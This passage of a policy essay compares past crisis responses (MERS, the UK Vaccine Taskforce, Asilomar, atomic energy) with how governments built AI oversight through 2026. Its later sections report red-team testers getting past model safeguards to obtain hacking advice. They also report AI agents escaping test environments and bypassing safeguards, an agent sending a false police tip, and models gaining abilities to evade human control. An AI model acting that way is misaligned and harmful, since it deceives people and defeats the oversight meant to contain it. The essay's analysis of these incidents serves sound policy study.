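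However, someone had to build that capacity, and British officials had much of the same information. In February 2016 they held Exercise Alice, which simulated 50 cases of MERS in England. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak and discussed quarantine. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan for expanding testing and a briefing paper on South Korea. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody wrote the briefing paper. A year later Public Health England said it had done everything it could about limited laboratory capacity and was unlikely to use private laboratories.

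So South Korea's success also depended on a general ability to carry out a plan after the emergency is over. It also had a stronger motive, because MERS had killed dozens of its people and caused a national scandal. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, was also quick to test and quarantine people in 2020. Governments may build capacity for a specific threat mainly after a painful failure. If the first failure could be the worst, they would have to learn from smaller failures or from other countries, which Britain failed to do.

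South Korea's preparations also worked because the new virus resembled the old one. Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, told the inquiry that nobody can prepare a specific response to every possibility, but that some "generic capabilities" help with many. South Korea's laboratories and contact tracers were such capabilities, as were the public health services that Henderson wanted to strengthen against bioterrorism.

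### The UK Vaccine Taskforce

The British government locked down too late, but it also ran one of the world's most successful vaccine programmes. In April 2020 it set up the Vaccine Taskforce, a temporary unit whose staff included civil servants and drug industry specialists. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had spent decades investing in new medicines, led it from May and reported to the prime minister.

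No regulator had ever licensed a vaccine against a human coronavirus, so the taskforce had to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. By the end of the year it had agreed to buy seven, of four types. If each had, hypothetically, an independent 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 92 percent (1 − 0.7⁷). The real chances were correlated because nearly all the vaccines targeted the same protein on the virus's surface, but choosing several types still reduced the risk that one flaw would make them all fail.

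In December 2020 the United Kingdom became the first country to approve a Covid-19 vaccine that had completed large trials and to start a vaccination programme. Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds* reports that health workers gave about 132 million doses in 2021. By June 2022 about 87 percent of people over 12 had received two doses. Hello Rayo's *Covid-19 vaccine rollout a "success story"* reports that the inquiry cited a study which estimated that the vaccines saved nearly half a million lives in England and Scotland.

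The taskforce's staff knew which companies could make a vaccine and what to put in the contracts. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* (2026) also credits the country's research infrastructure, an inventive medicines regulator and ministers' willingness to pay for vaccines that might fail. Starmer (2026), prime minister when the inquiry published its findings, also credited the universal health system, which could reach the whole population. The Oxford researchers who developed one of the vaccines had already used the same method in their work on MERS. The taskforce got results quickly because general institutions could test, approve and deliver the vaccines it bought.

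Another temporary unit, England's NHS Test and Trace, did much worse despite a two-year budget of £37 billion. In March 2021 the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that Test and Trace could not point to any measurable effect on the pandemic. The country had strong vaccine science when the Vaccine Taskforce began, but it had to build mass testing and tracing almost from nothing, so a special unit with plenty of money was not enough.

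Ministers also faced different decisions. Buying several vaccines cost money, but a lockdown closed businesses and kept people from seeing their families. A government may be good at risking money on a new technology and bad at imposing unpopular restrictions in time. The British government later cited the Vaccine Taskforce as the model for the team that became the AI Security Institute. The institute's staff can test an AI model, but they cannot make a minister's decision to restrict it more popular.

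### Recombinant DNA, 1973–1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and copy them inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether this recombinant DNA could create a new disease. The scientists doing the work raised the alarm themselves. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed an experiment that would have put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, because a colleague warned him that the virus caused tumours in rodents.

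At a conference in June 1973, scientists who had heard about the new methods voted to warn the US National Academy of Sciences. A year later Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how the work could resume. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For some experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

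The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biological research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Scientists had discovered the risk, and the NIH could not have written the rules without them. But it had advisory committees, procedures for public comment and the power to withhold grants from laboratories that broke the rules. Until then, the scientists' agreement had depended on goodwill. Noticing the problem took mainly specific knowledge, but turning a voluntary pause into lasting rules depended more on general competence.

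An ordinary city government also found a reasonable way to make a decision about recombinant DNA, a technology it had never heard of a year earlier. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of local citizens, most of whom knew little biology. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months, then recommended allowing the work with somewhat stricter precautions than the federal ones.

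The circumstances of the Asilomar meeting were unusually favourable. The field was small, and most of its researchers knew each other and depended on public money. A pause of some months did them little harm, and few companies had anything to lose. The federal guidelines did not bind private companies, which would be a serious gap for a technology led by companies, as AI is. The meeting also did not address deliberate misuse.

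The institutions may also have been lucky. The experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared, and NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s. Scientists and officials agreed on precautions within three years, but we don't know whether those precautions would have contained a dangerous organism.

### Atomic energy, 1939–1946

Physicists gave the first warning about atomic weapons. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months several physicists saw that this might make a bomb possible. After Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in October 1939, a government committee looked into the matter, but its first research grant was only $6,000. In 1941 British scientists sent a report explaining that a bomb was feasible, and the committee's chairman locked it in his safe. Physicists had the specific knowledge, but the American government made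 little use of it for two years.

The Manhattan Project moved very fast once senior science administrators and the army took over. General Leslie Groves, who had just overseen construction of the Pentagon, took charge in September 1942. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, cost about $2 billion and tested a bomb in July 1945. Groves knew little nuclear physics but knew how to buy land, choose contractors and get scarce materials in wartime.

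The ordinary engineering habit of leaving a margin for error proved useful with nuclear reactors, an entirely new kind of machine. Physicists calculated that the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, needed about 1,500 channels for uranium fuel. Engineers from the chemical company DuPont built 2,004 to be safe. When the reactor started up in September 1944, it soon shut itself down because one of the products of the nuclear reaction was absorbing too many neutrons. Loading the extra channels with fuel solved the problem. The physicist John Wheeler had warned that something like this might happen, so specific knowledge helped too, but a margin can help even when nobody knows exactly what will go wrong.

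The project is also the clearest example of the earlier objection that competence can create a danger sooner. The same government then failed to bring the danger under international control, despite good advice. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, and they refused. In March 1946 a group that included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory, and several business executives proposed a plan for international control in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

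The Acheson-Lilienthal Report's reasoning was technically strong. The same materials and many of the same plants could be used for power or for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions, which is very hard. The report proposed that an international authority own uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any country caught operating its own mine or such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for.

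Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first, while the United States meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American approach, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

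The United States had both general competence and specific knowledge, but neither could make the American and Soviet governments trust each other. The plan for international control of atomic energy may have been bound to fail, since Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and the plan would have required him to let foreigners run his most secret plants. A danger that crosses borders requires competence in institutions that several countries share, and in 1946 those institutions were only a few months old.

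### How much weight the cases can bear

People choose case histories after the outcomes are known, so their choice can determine the conclusion. The 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer makes international control look more effective than the history of nuclear weapons does. Leaded petrol, which governments allowed for decades after doctors had warned about it, makes regulators look worse.

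Luck is also hard to rule out. Suppose good institutions succeed against new dangers 60 percent of the time and poor ones 40 percent. A single success then multiplies the odds that an institution is good by only 1.5. Five independent successes would multiply them by about 7.6 (1.5⁵), but only if the cases had not been chosen for their success. The Vaccine Taskforce chose well, but it also faced a virus that proved fairly easy to vaccinate against. By contrast, researchers have sought an HIV vaccine for about 40 years without finding one.

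Hindsight also makes ignored warnings look clearer than they were. In 2009 Britain prepared for a severe flu pandemic, but the pandemic was mild. A government that acted on every warning would waste a lot of money and might lose the public's trust, so ignoring some warnings is reasonable. This excuse is weaker for Exercise Alice, because its participants had already agreed on what to do.

The more reliable comparisons are within a single country, such as South Korea in 2015 and 2020 or the United Kingdom in the spring and autumn of 2020. These hold wealth and political system roughly constant. They still can't show how often competence helps, because they involve only two countries and one family of viruses.

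### What COVID-19 implies for AI

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) in the first months of the pandemic. The essay draws lessons for a future in which AI transforms the world over years instead of suddenly. The researcher Paul Christiano had defined this "slow takeoff" as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

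Krakovna argued that most institutions wasted their chances to learn from earlier problems, respond to warning signs and agree in time that COVID-19 was serious. Many people had expected a slow takeoff to be safer because it would give institutions the same chances, with weaker AI systems as the earlier problems to learn from. Institutions had seen SARS but didn't apply its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China, but most failed to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020, many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu.

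The British inquiry's findings, four and five years later, support her points about learning and warnings. A British exercise on SARS in June 2003 had already stressed contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and the capacity to treat a surge of patients. The inquiry also adds a point about consensus that she did not mention, which is that British officials had agreed long before the pandemic that the country was well prepared. Her argument is weaker as a claim about institutions in general, since South Korea and Taiwan did learn from earlier outbreaks.

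Institutions may also improve with practice. A later comment on Krakovna's essay noted that governments seemed to react faster to the Omicron variant in late 2021 than to the original virus, and suggested that smaller AI disasters might train them in the same way. The inquiry only partly supports this, since by 2021 the British governments were better at planning their exit from lockdown but still had no detailed plan for a variant that could escape the vaccines.

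Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, gave Krakovna three reasons to be more hopeful about AI. The first was that the pandemic had produced many new problems, such as broken supply chains, while the basic causes of dangerous behaviour in AI would change little as systems became more powerful. Raemon, a writer in the same online discussion, answered that the worst failures in the pandemic involved simple problems that people already understood. Shah agreed that this weakened his point.

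Raemon's reply has held up very well. Expanding laboratory capacity, tracing contacts and storing masks were all familiar measures. Shah's claim about AI is harder to judge, because it depends on how AI systems develop. For example, stronger systems may be better at recognising safety tests, which would make the old tests less reliable. Similarly, the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19 are closely related, but people without symptoms spread COVID-19, which made the controls used against SARS much less effective.

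Shah's second reason was that he expected governments to have several years for the main decisions about AI, whereas most had taken about two months to act on COVID-19. He was right that there would be years, since more than six have passed. But Britain had almost 17 years between the first SARS exercise and COVID-19 and never built a testing system that it could expand. Shah also warned that AI might never cause the kind of crisis that forces governments to decide quickly. That fits what happened in Britain between outbreaks, when the board that ministers set up after Exercise Cygnus to prepare for a flu pandemic did not meet for a year from November 2018.

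His third reason was that people can prevent dangerous AI in a way they cannot prevent new viruses. A virus spreads whether or not anyone approves, but a company has to decide to build and release an AI system. This is probably the most important difference between the two dangers, and it still holds. Taking advantage of it requires specialists who can recognise a dangerous system beforehand, and officials or executives who will then stop it. The British flu strategy is a warning, because it planned for hundreds of thousands of deaths without seriously considering how to prevent them.

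*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later post about the whole pandemic, argues that people should expect a middling response to AI, because the median outcome is usually what happens. A reader objected that if most possible outcomes are fatal, the median outcome is fatal too. The objection is sound. A middling response was survivable in the pandemic because COVID-19 killed about 1 percent or less of the people it infected, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI.

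Wei Dai, a computer scientist, was more pessimistic than Krakovna. He expected AI risk to become a political fight in which dangerous systems would find human allies who blocked an effective response. He therefore thought that making institutions more competent would require large reforms to democratic politics. He doubted that anyone would find easy reforms, because political dysfunction is a well-known problem and people would already have adopted any easy solution.

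Dai was right to expect politics to matter. In Northern Ireland, disputes between parties made decisions chaotic, and in December 2020 all four British governments kept planning to relax restrictions for Christmas while cases rose quickly. But his argument that no easy improvements remain is too strong. South Korea changed its laws and laboratories within five years without first fixing its political problems. Britain could have made at least one improvement with almost no effort. Nobody assigned the 12 actions from Exercise Alice for nearly four years, though someone at the health department could have done it in an afternoon.

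## How governments have handled advanced AI so far

South Korea built its system for testing new diseases after MERS killed 38 people. AI has not yet caused an emergency of that kind, so governments have had to decide how much to prepare based only on warnings and smaller incidents. Their actions up to December 2026 show what they have lacked so far, whether knowledge, speed, legal power, technical judgment or the will to act, but not how they would cope with a catastrophe.

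### Building expertise in Britain

In June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release, the technology investor Ian Hogarth began chairing a new British government team on AI. According to the team's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), the science department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, and he had paused his PhD to take the job. The department knew how to fund research and consult on policy, but it could not have tested a model itself.

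Ordinary competence had not produced this expertise, but it helped the government acquire it quickly once ministers wanted it. Within 11 weeks, the combined frontier AI experience of the taskforce's researchers rose from three years to more than 50. The taskforce followed the model of the Vaccine Taskforce and put researchers alongside experienced officials. Its research director, Yarin Gal, led a machine-learning group at Oxford, while its director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Its advisory board included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ as well as AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

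Hogarth was describing his own team, and years of experience are a crude measure of what a team can do. But the team kept growing, from the more than 30 technical researchers counted in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) to over 100 by 2026.

In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave several reasons for having a specialist body, including that most tests of advanced AI took place inside the companies that made it, where outsiders could not verify the results, and that some tests required secret knowledge about weapons that only governments had. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release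 one. The government was therefore trying to improve its knowledge of AI, and it left the question of legal power for later.

Hiring was the hardest part. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," the taskforce wrote in its second report, quoted by Computer Weekly. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AI Security Institute staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. Paying 100 researchers £1 million each would cost more than the institute's entire annual budget of £66 million, so a modest reform of civil service pay would not close the gap. The institute depends on people who are willing to earn much less for a few years.

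### What the institute has found

The institute's first published tests, in spring 2024, found that even basic tricks could get past the safeguards on publicly available models. Two years later it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, the New York Times reports. Its testers got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice after about six hours. They share such results with the companies, which try to fix the problems.

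The institute can also work fast. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. It also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

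These results are good evidence that a government can acquire technical judgment about AI within three years. But a failed attack on a safeguard may only mean that the testers missed something, and the institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't judge its quality. It is also unclear how much its staff know about the models. The New York Times reports that they receive no information about how companies train the leading models, while the institute says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if the companies explain their general methods but keep the details private.

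The institute was good at anticipating developments in AI. Its testing priorities in November 2023 included systems that might deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist attempts to intervene. In May 2024 Hogarth wrote that the next generation of models might make possible capable AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and that this could change the kind of risk AI posed. According to the House of Lords Library, the institute reported in December 2025 that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. The library adds that experts disagree about when, if ever, such loss of control will become a significant risk.

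One part of the British government was paying attention to the right developments while forecasters were underestimating AI progress. The delays came later, when other people had to decide what to do.

### Tests without powers

The institute can test a model only if the developer lets it. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies agreed to cooperate, but in a May 2024 report, summarised by WiredGov, MPs raised concerns that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release. Hogarth wrote the same month that there had been "real engagement" from the leading companies. In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with companies and the US government to "retain" early access (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including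 Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A capable government had kept its early access by negotiating, but it would have had no legal remedy if the talks had failed.

The lack of power would be more serious in an emergency. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, published a report on how ready Britain was for a major AI incident. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes its conclusion that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The think tank wanted the government to have emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. It also wanted companies to be required to report serious incidents. It based its framework on Britain's biological security strategy, so part of its proposal reused a method officials had already developed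 for another danger.

Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that in a crisis officials might pull levers and find "they're not really attached to anything". He was referring to laws written 20 or 50 years ago without AI in mind. However, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 does give British ministers a general power to make very broad temporary regulations in an emergency, whatever its cause. But the government didn't use the act even in the pandemic, and officials who had never tried to apply it to an AI company would first have to decide whether the legal conditions were met and what to order the company to do.

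That delay could make a harmful AI agent much harder to contain. Suppose the agent starts on one computer and the number of computers it is running on doubles every two hours. A government that can give an order within six hours will be dealing with eight computers. If it takes two days to agree on a legal basis, the number will in theory be almost 17 million (2²⁴). Real growth would slow well before that, as the agent ran out of computers it could get into, but the first few hours would still matter most.

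In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, found most of the same gaps. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise and lists ten things Britain lacks, including powers to halt a model's deployment, mandatory incident reporting, a legal right to test models before release and enough protection for whistleblowers. The table shows how long some of these gaps had been on record.

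| Problem | Early warning | Position in autumn 2026 | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems acting outside human control | November 2023, in the institute's testing priorities | October: first steps towards a response plan | 35 |
| Developers withholding models from testers | May 2024, from MPs | November: access still voluntary | 30 |
| No power to restrict a model in a crisis | September 2025, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | November: still none | 14 |
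| No duty to report incidents | September 2025, from the same report | November: still none, though ministers were considering one | 14 |

Understanding these problems required no new technical knowledge. The government mainly lacked the will to act, although fourteen months is not long for legislation and a rushed law might have been a bad one. Ministers had promised an AI bill and kept delaying it, perhaps partly for the reason TIME gives for the think tank's own caution. The think tank designed its proposals to prepare for the consequences of dangerous models without regulating the models themselves, because the Trump administration would see such regulation as hostile. A middle-sized country's willingness to act depends partly on what larger countries will tolerate.

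The committee also points out that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament can't remove that limit by passing new powers. A British minister with a perfect emergency law could order a company to stop serving British customers, but could not make it shut down a data centre in Texas.

### The Burnham government's changes

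The institute's name and priorities have changed with its ministers. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said the new name better described the work the team had always done on serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and that the institute did not cover bias or freedom of speech. He added a team on criminal misuse. He also repeated a warning that the models themselves might be dangerous, not only the people misusing them, so the work on loss of control continued.

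A larger change came when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, describe an expanded Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and the promotion of Kanishka Narayan as AI minister. They argue that the Conservative and Labour governments of the previous three years had already built up many of the tools Burnham needs. American companies trusted the institute, and an industry of more than 12,500 people who check AI systems had grown up around it.

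The new government also has an AI Taskforce that reports directly to the prime minister. Its chair, Patrick (now Lord) Vallance, told the COVID inquiry that some generic capabilities help against many threats. Reporting to the prime minister should speed up decisions that departments would otherwise argue over. But the plans for AI incidents now involve the National Cyber Security Centre, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the AI Security Institute, with the Cabinet Office making the announcement. In an emergency, someone would have to know which of them was in charge. It is too early to tell whether the reorganisation has made this clearer.

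Some of the government's work in 2026 relied on general competence. Cyber specialists ran two pilot programmes in which AI searched government software for weaknesses. Narayan reports that they found and addressed 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. Fixing ordinary faults protects against criminals, foreign spies and AI agents, so the specialists didn't need to predict which would attack first. The figure doesn't show how serious the weaknesses were or how many remain.

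*U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Narayan as saying in September that "testing is good but clearly insufficient". He takes the worries of people inside AI companies seriously but thinks getting from today's risks to human extinction takes some severe leaps of logic. Ministers who hold that view may reasonably put fraud and cyberattacks first, and would have less reason to hurry with powers that matter mainly in the worst cases. Calls for regulation have still grown louder, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position among them as delicate.

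### The United States

The United States has more AI expertise than any other country, but most of it is outside the government. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank in Washington, found that technical knowledge of advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up.

The US government founded its AI Safety Institute soon after Britain did and nearly lost it in early 2025. Vice President JD Vance had just said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the new Trump administration was targeting the institute as part of mass firings of probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or two in a federal job. The firings across government had nothing to do with AI, but they would have removed most of the institute's AI testing staff,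 who were on probation because the institute was new.

The US AI Safety Institute survived. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* explains that the administration revised its memo to say that it was not ordering agencies to fire probationary staff. The administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The episode still shows how easily a general personnel decision can destroy specialist capacity. Expert units need a competent government around them partly to prevent their accidental abolition.

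CAISI remains small. According to the New York Times, it was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British institute receives £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because American intelligence agencies and national laboratories also employ AI specialists. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that helps protect power grids, hospitals and government networks, lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025. An October 2026 Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, calls on the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once.

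Some American commentators worry more about the lack of a settled process. AEI's *America is improvising its way through AI governance* argues that every ad hoc intervention sets a precedent that either leads towards a predictable process or makes the next intervention more arbitrary. It also argues that delay becomes more harmful as AI improves, because each safety question gets harder to answer. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) similarly says frontier AI is exposing limits in how people test it and in how the United States governs new risks.

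The value of more competence depends on whether the government wants to act. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* makes the case for competence, arguing that federal agencies that are slow to use AI will be unable to respond effectively to crises that AI causes, although adopting it carelessly could also backfire. A reader replied in the paper's online discussion that the obstacle to good AI regulation is the government's lack of willingness, not its lack of competence.

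Ahmed reports that in 2026 President Trump called talk of AI risks a hoax and said that controlling the pace of American research would give China an advantage. The White House reportedly told other G20 countries to avoid new global rules. Neither position came from a lack of staff. In May, however, the administration was considering rules for vetting new models, somewhat like the British approach, and by September both Democrats and Republicans were calling for legislation.

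Political will can also change much faster than expertise. A serious accident could make a reluctant president eager to act overnight, but CAISI would need much longer to hire and train a hundred specialists. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a government will want to act in time, and that it would then succeed 10 percent of the time without experts and 40 percent of the time with them. Hiring the experts in advance raises the overall chance of success from 3 to 12 percent. Making the government certain to act, but without experts, raises it to only 10 percent. With some other numbers, persuading the government to act would help more, but experts can be worth hiring even under a government that doesn't yet want their advice.

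### Responses to the incidents of 2026

According to the British committee, AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards during 2026. None caused a disaster, but the incidents tested how officials find out about a problem and what they can do about it.

In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police's ordinary handling of tips seems to have prevented any harm, since the tip was marked as spam without anyone needing to know that an AI system had sent it. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The police could not have investigated sooner, because a strange message from an AI agent looks much like one from anyone else.

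So the problem was a lack of information, which the company was best placed to supply. More skilled detectives would not have solved this, but a duty to report incidents within days might have. That duty would have helped only once the company noticed. If Anthropic needed most of the two months to detect the tip, a reporting deadline would have saved little time, and better internal monitoring would have saved more.

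The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, didn't need a new AI law to act, because it could already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

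The FTC's investigation is one of the better examples of general competence carrying over to AI. The FTC's lawyers know how to demand documents, question executives and spot broken promises, and those skills apply to AI companies as well as to car dealers. But consumer law covers companies that mislead or unfairly harm their customers, and a company could be completely honest about a model that is too dangerous to release. An investigation that takes months also can't contain an agent that is already loose. When OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test environment for a second time in September, the company itself announced a pause in training.

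The British government responded in October with several announcements. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) concedes that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that responding to one would take new expertise and capabilities. This is the sceptics' argument, made by a government with long experience of emergencies. Ministers also said they would look at how companies could identify and report near misses. Aviation relies heavily on such reports, and the people who worked with nuclear weapons during the Cold War suffered from not having them.

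In the same announcement, Narayan advised developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was good advice, but Narayan could only make it a request because the minister had no power to stop a release.

### China, Europe and the incident channel

China has gone further in planning for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, which brings them into its general emergency system. In September 2024 a group of AI experts including the computer scientist Andrew Yao called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergencies. By that December a Chinese national standards committee had drafted a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. It issued the guide in September 2025, about a year before Britain announced the first steps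 towards its own plan.

This is the kind of all-hazards planning Quarantelli recommended, but somebody still has to know how to find and stop the software. China wrote its guide fairly quickly. However, like the pandemic plans counted in the Global Health Security Index, the guide doesn't show whether officials could carry it out.

The European Union chose to regulate AI directly, and the process has been slow. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose models. The act came into force in August 2024. Under its original timetable, the commission could start enforcing the rules for those models in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. EU officials had ample legal skill, and the act gives them powers that Britain lacks, but AI improves from month to month and changed greatly while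 they were working on the law.

Governments need a way to talk to each other during international AI incidents. Chatham House argues that they should draft agreements in advance, as they already do in arms control and finance, because decision-makers in a crisis have little time and should not have to negotiate from scratch. It also recommends diplomatic back channels. In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The two countries agreed to less than the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed for atomic energy in 1946, but a channel needs much less trust than the shared ownership of dangerous plants that the report proposed. The channel's value will depend on whether either country would use it to admit a mistake.

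### Crisis exercises

No government has been through an AI catastrophe, so some researchers have tried to simulate one with games. The best known is Intelligence Rising, which Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described in a 2024 paper based on 43 games over four years. Teams play governments and AI companies, decide what to research and which policies to adopt, and see how the world changes as AI becomes more powerful.

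The organisers reported that races between the teams were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe usually depended on cooperation. Teams often reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep. Cybersecurity mattered a lot, since a team that could not protect its models lost its lead. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game. These conclusions are the impressions of the people who wrote the rules and ran the games, not the results of a controlled experiment.

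RAND has run exercises that are closer to a real emergency meeting. In one, players acted as senior American national security officials while cyberattacks of unknown origin damaged the country. Their preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. Officials can threaten or bargain with a foreign government, but they have to find and shut down an AI system that nobody controls. Officials who are good at handling crises in general may therefore start by preparing for the wrong one, so it helps to have technical staff who can trace an attack before anyone chooses a strategy.

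A game can reveal that something is missing. If players try to order a cloud company to shut down an account and nobody in the room knows which law allows it, that gap probably exists outside the game too. Games also let people practise working together before they have to. But we can't use them to estimate how likely something is in the real world. If a treaty survived in none of 43 independent games, we could be fairly confident that treaties survive less than 7 percent of the time in that game, with those rules and that sort of player. The chance in the real world could still be 1 percent or 50 percent. Players also know that nobody will die or lose an election, which probably makes them both bolder and more willing to take advice.

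The British government has also started to use imagined futures. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) describes a set that the Government Office for Science published in July. Scenarios help officials judge whether a policy would work in several different futures, but unlike exercises, they don't test whether officials could carry it out in a crisis. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants regular exercises that include the leading AI companies, which seems sensible because the companies would hold most of the information. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also proposes measures to take before a crisis, such as protecting models from theft and building a strong safety culture in the companies that make them.

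Exercises cost little compared with what they might prevent, but they help only if somebody acts on the results. Britain's pandemic exercises in 2016 identified the right problems, but the people in charge did not fix them.

### Falling behind or doing what was asked

Many of the people closest to this work think governments are falling behind. Jade Leung, then the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, told the New York Times that she lost sleep over how fast the technology was moving compared with the institutions that have to respond. Olivia Shen, an Australian policy researcher who admires the British institute, said governments were "losing pace every day". The committee of MPs says that the most capable models are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks.

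On a more favourable reading, governments have done much of what anyone asked of them. Ministers told the AI Security Institute to keep the country from being surprised, not to stop dangerous models. It built a respected team, found flaws before criminals could use them and identified agents as a coming problem two years early. Its founders had "no playbook" to follow, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since set up similar bodies. Ordinary institutions also did useful work, including the British cyber specialists and the FTC's lawyers. All of this cost very little by government standards.

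Both readings fit the facts because they use different tests. Britain has done well on knowledge and technical judgment, and better than a sceptic in early 2023 had reason to expect. A competent civil service could hire the right people and give them useful work. But the government had made little progress on legal power by the end of 2026, even though the institute's findings kept strengthening the case for it. Pessimists would be right that knowing about a danger is worth little to a government that can't act on it. Optimists can reply that a law written in 2023, before anyone in government understood the technology, might have been useless by now.

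The optimistic reading also depends on the incidents staying small. Voluntary access, a request that companies not release unsafe systems and an investigation that takes months are adequate for false tips and leaky test environments. If a company's commercial interests conflicted sharply with the institute's recommendations, the outcome would show how much of Britain's influence depends on goodwill.

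Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the committee wants it to use the year to secure a global convention on AI safety. Burnham has offered Britain, which has real expertise, as an honest broker. But the United States, whose companies build many of the most powerful models, has reportedly already told the other members to leave the subject alone.
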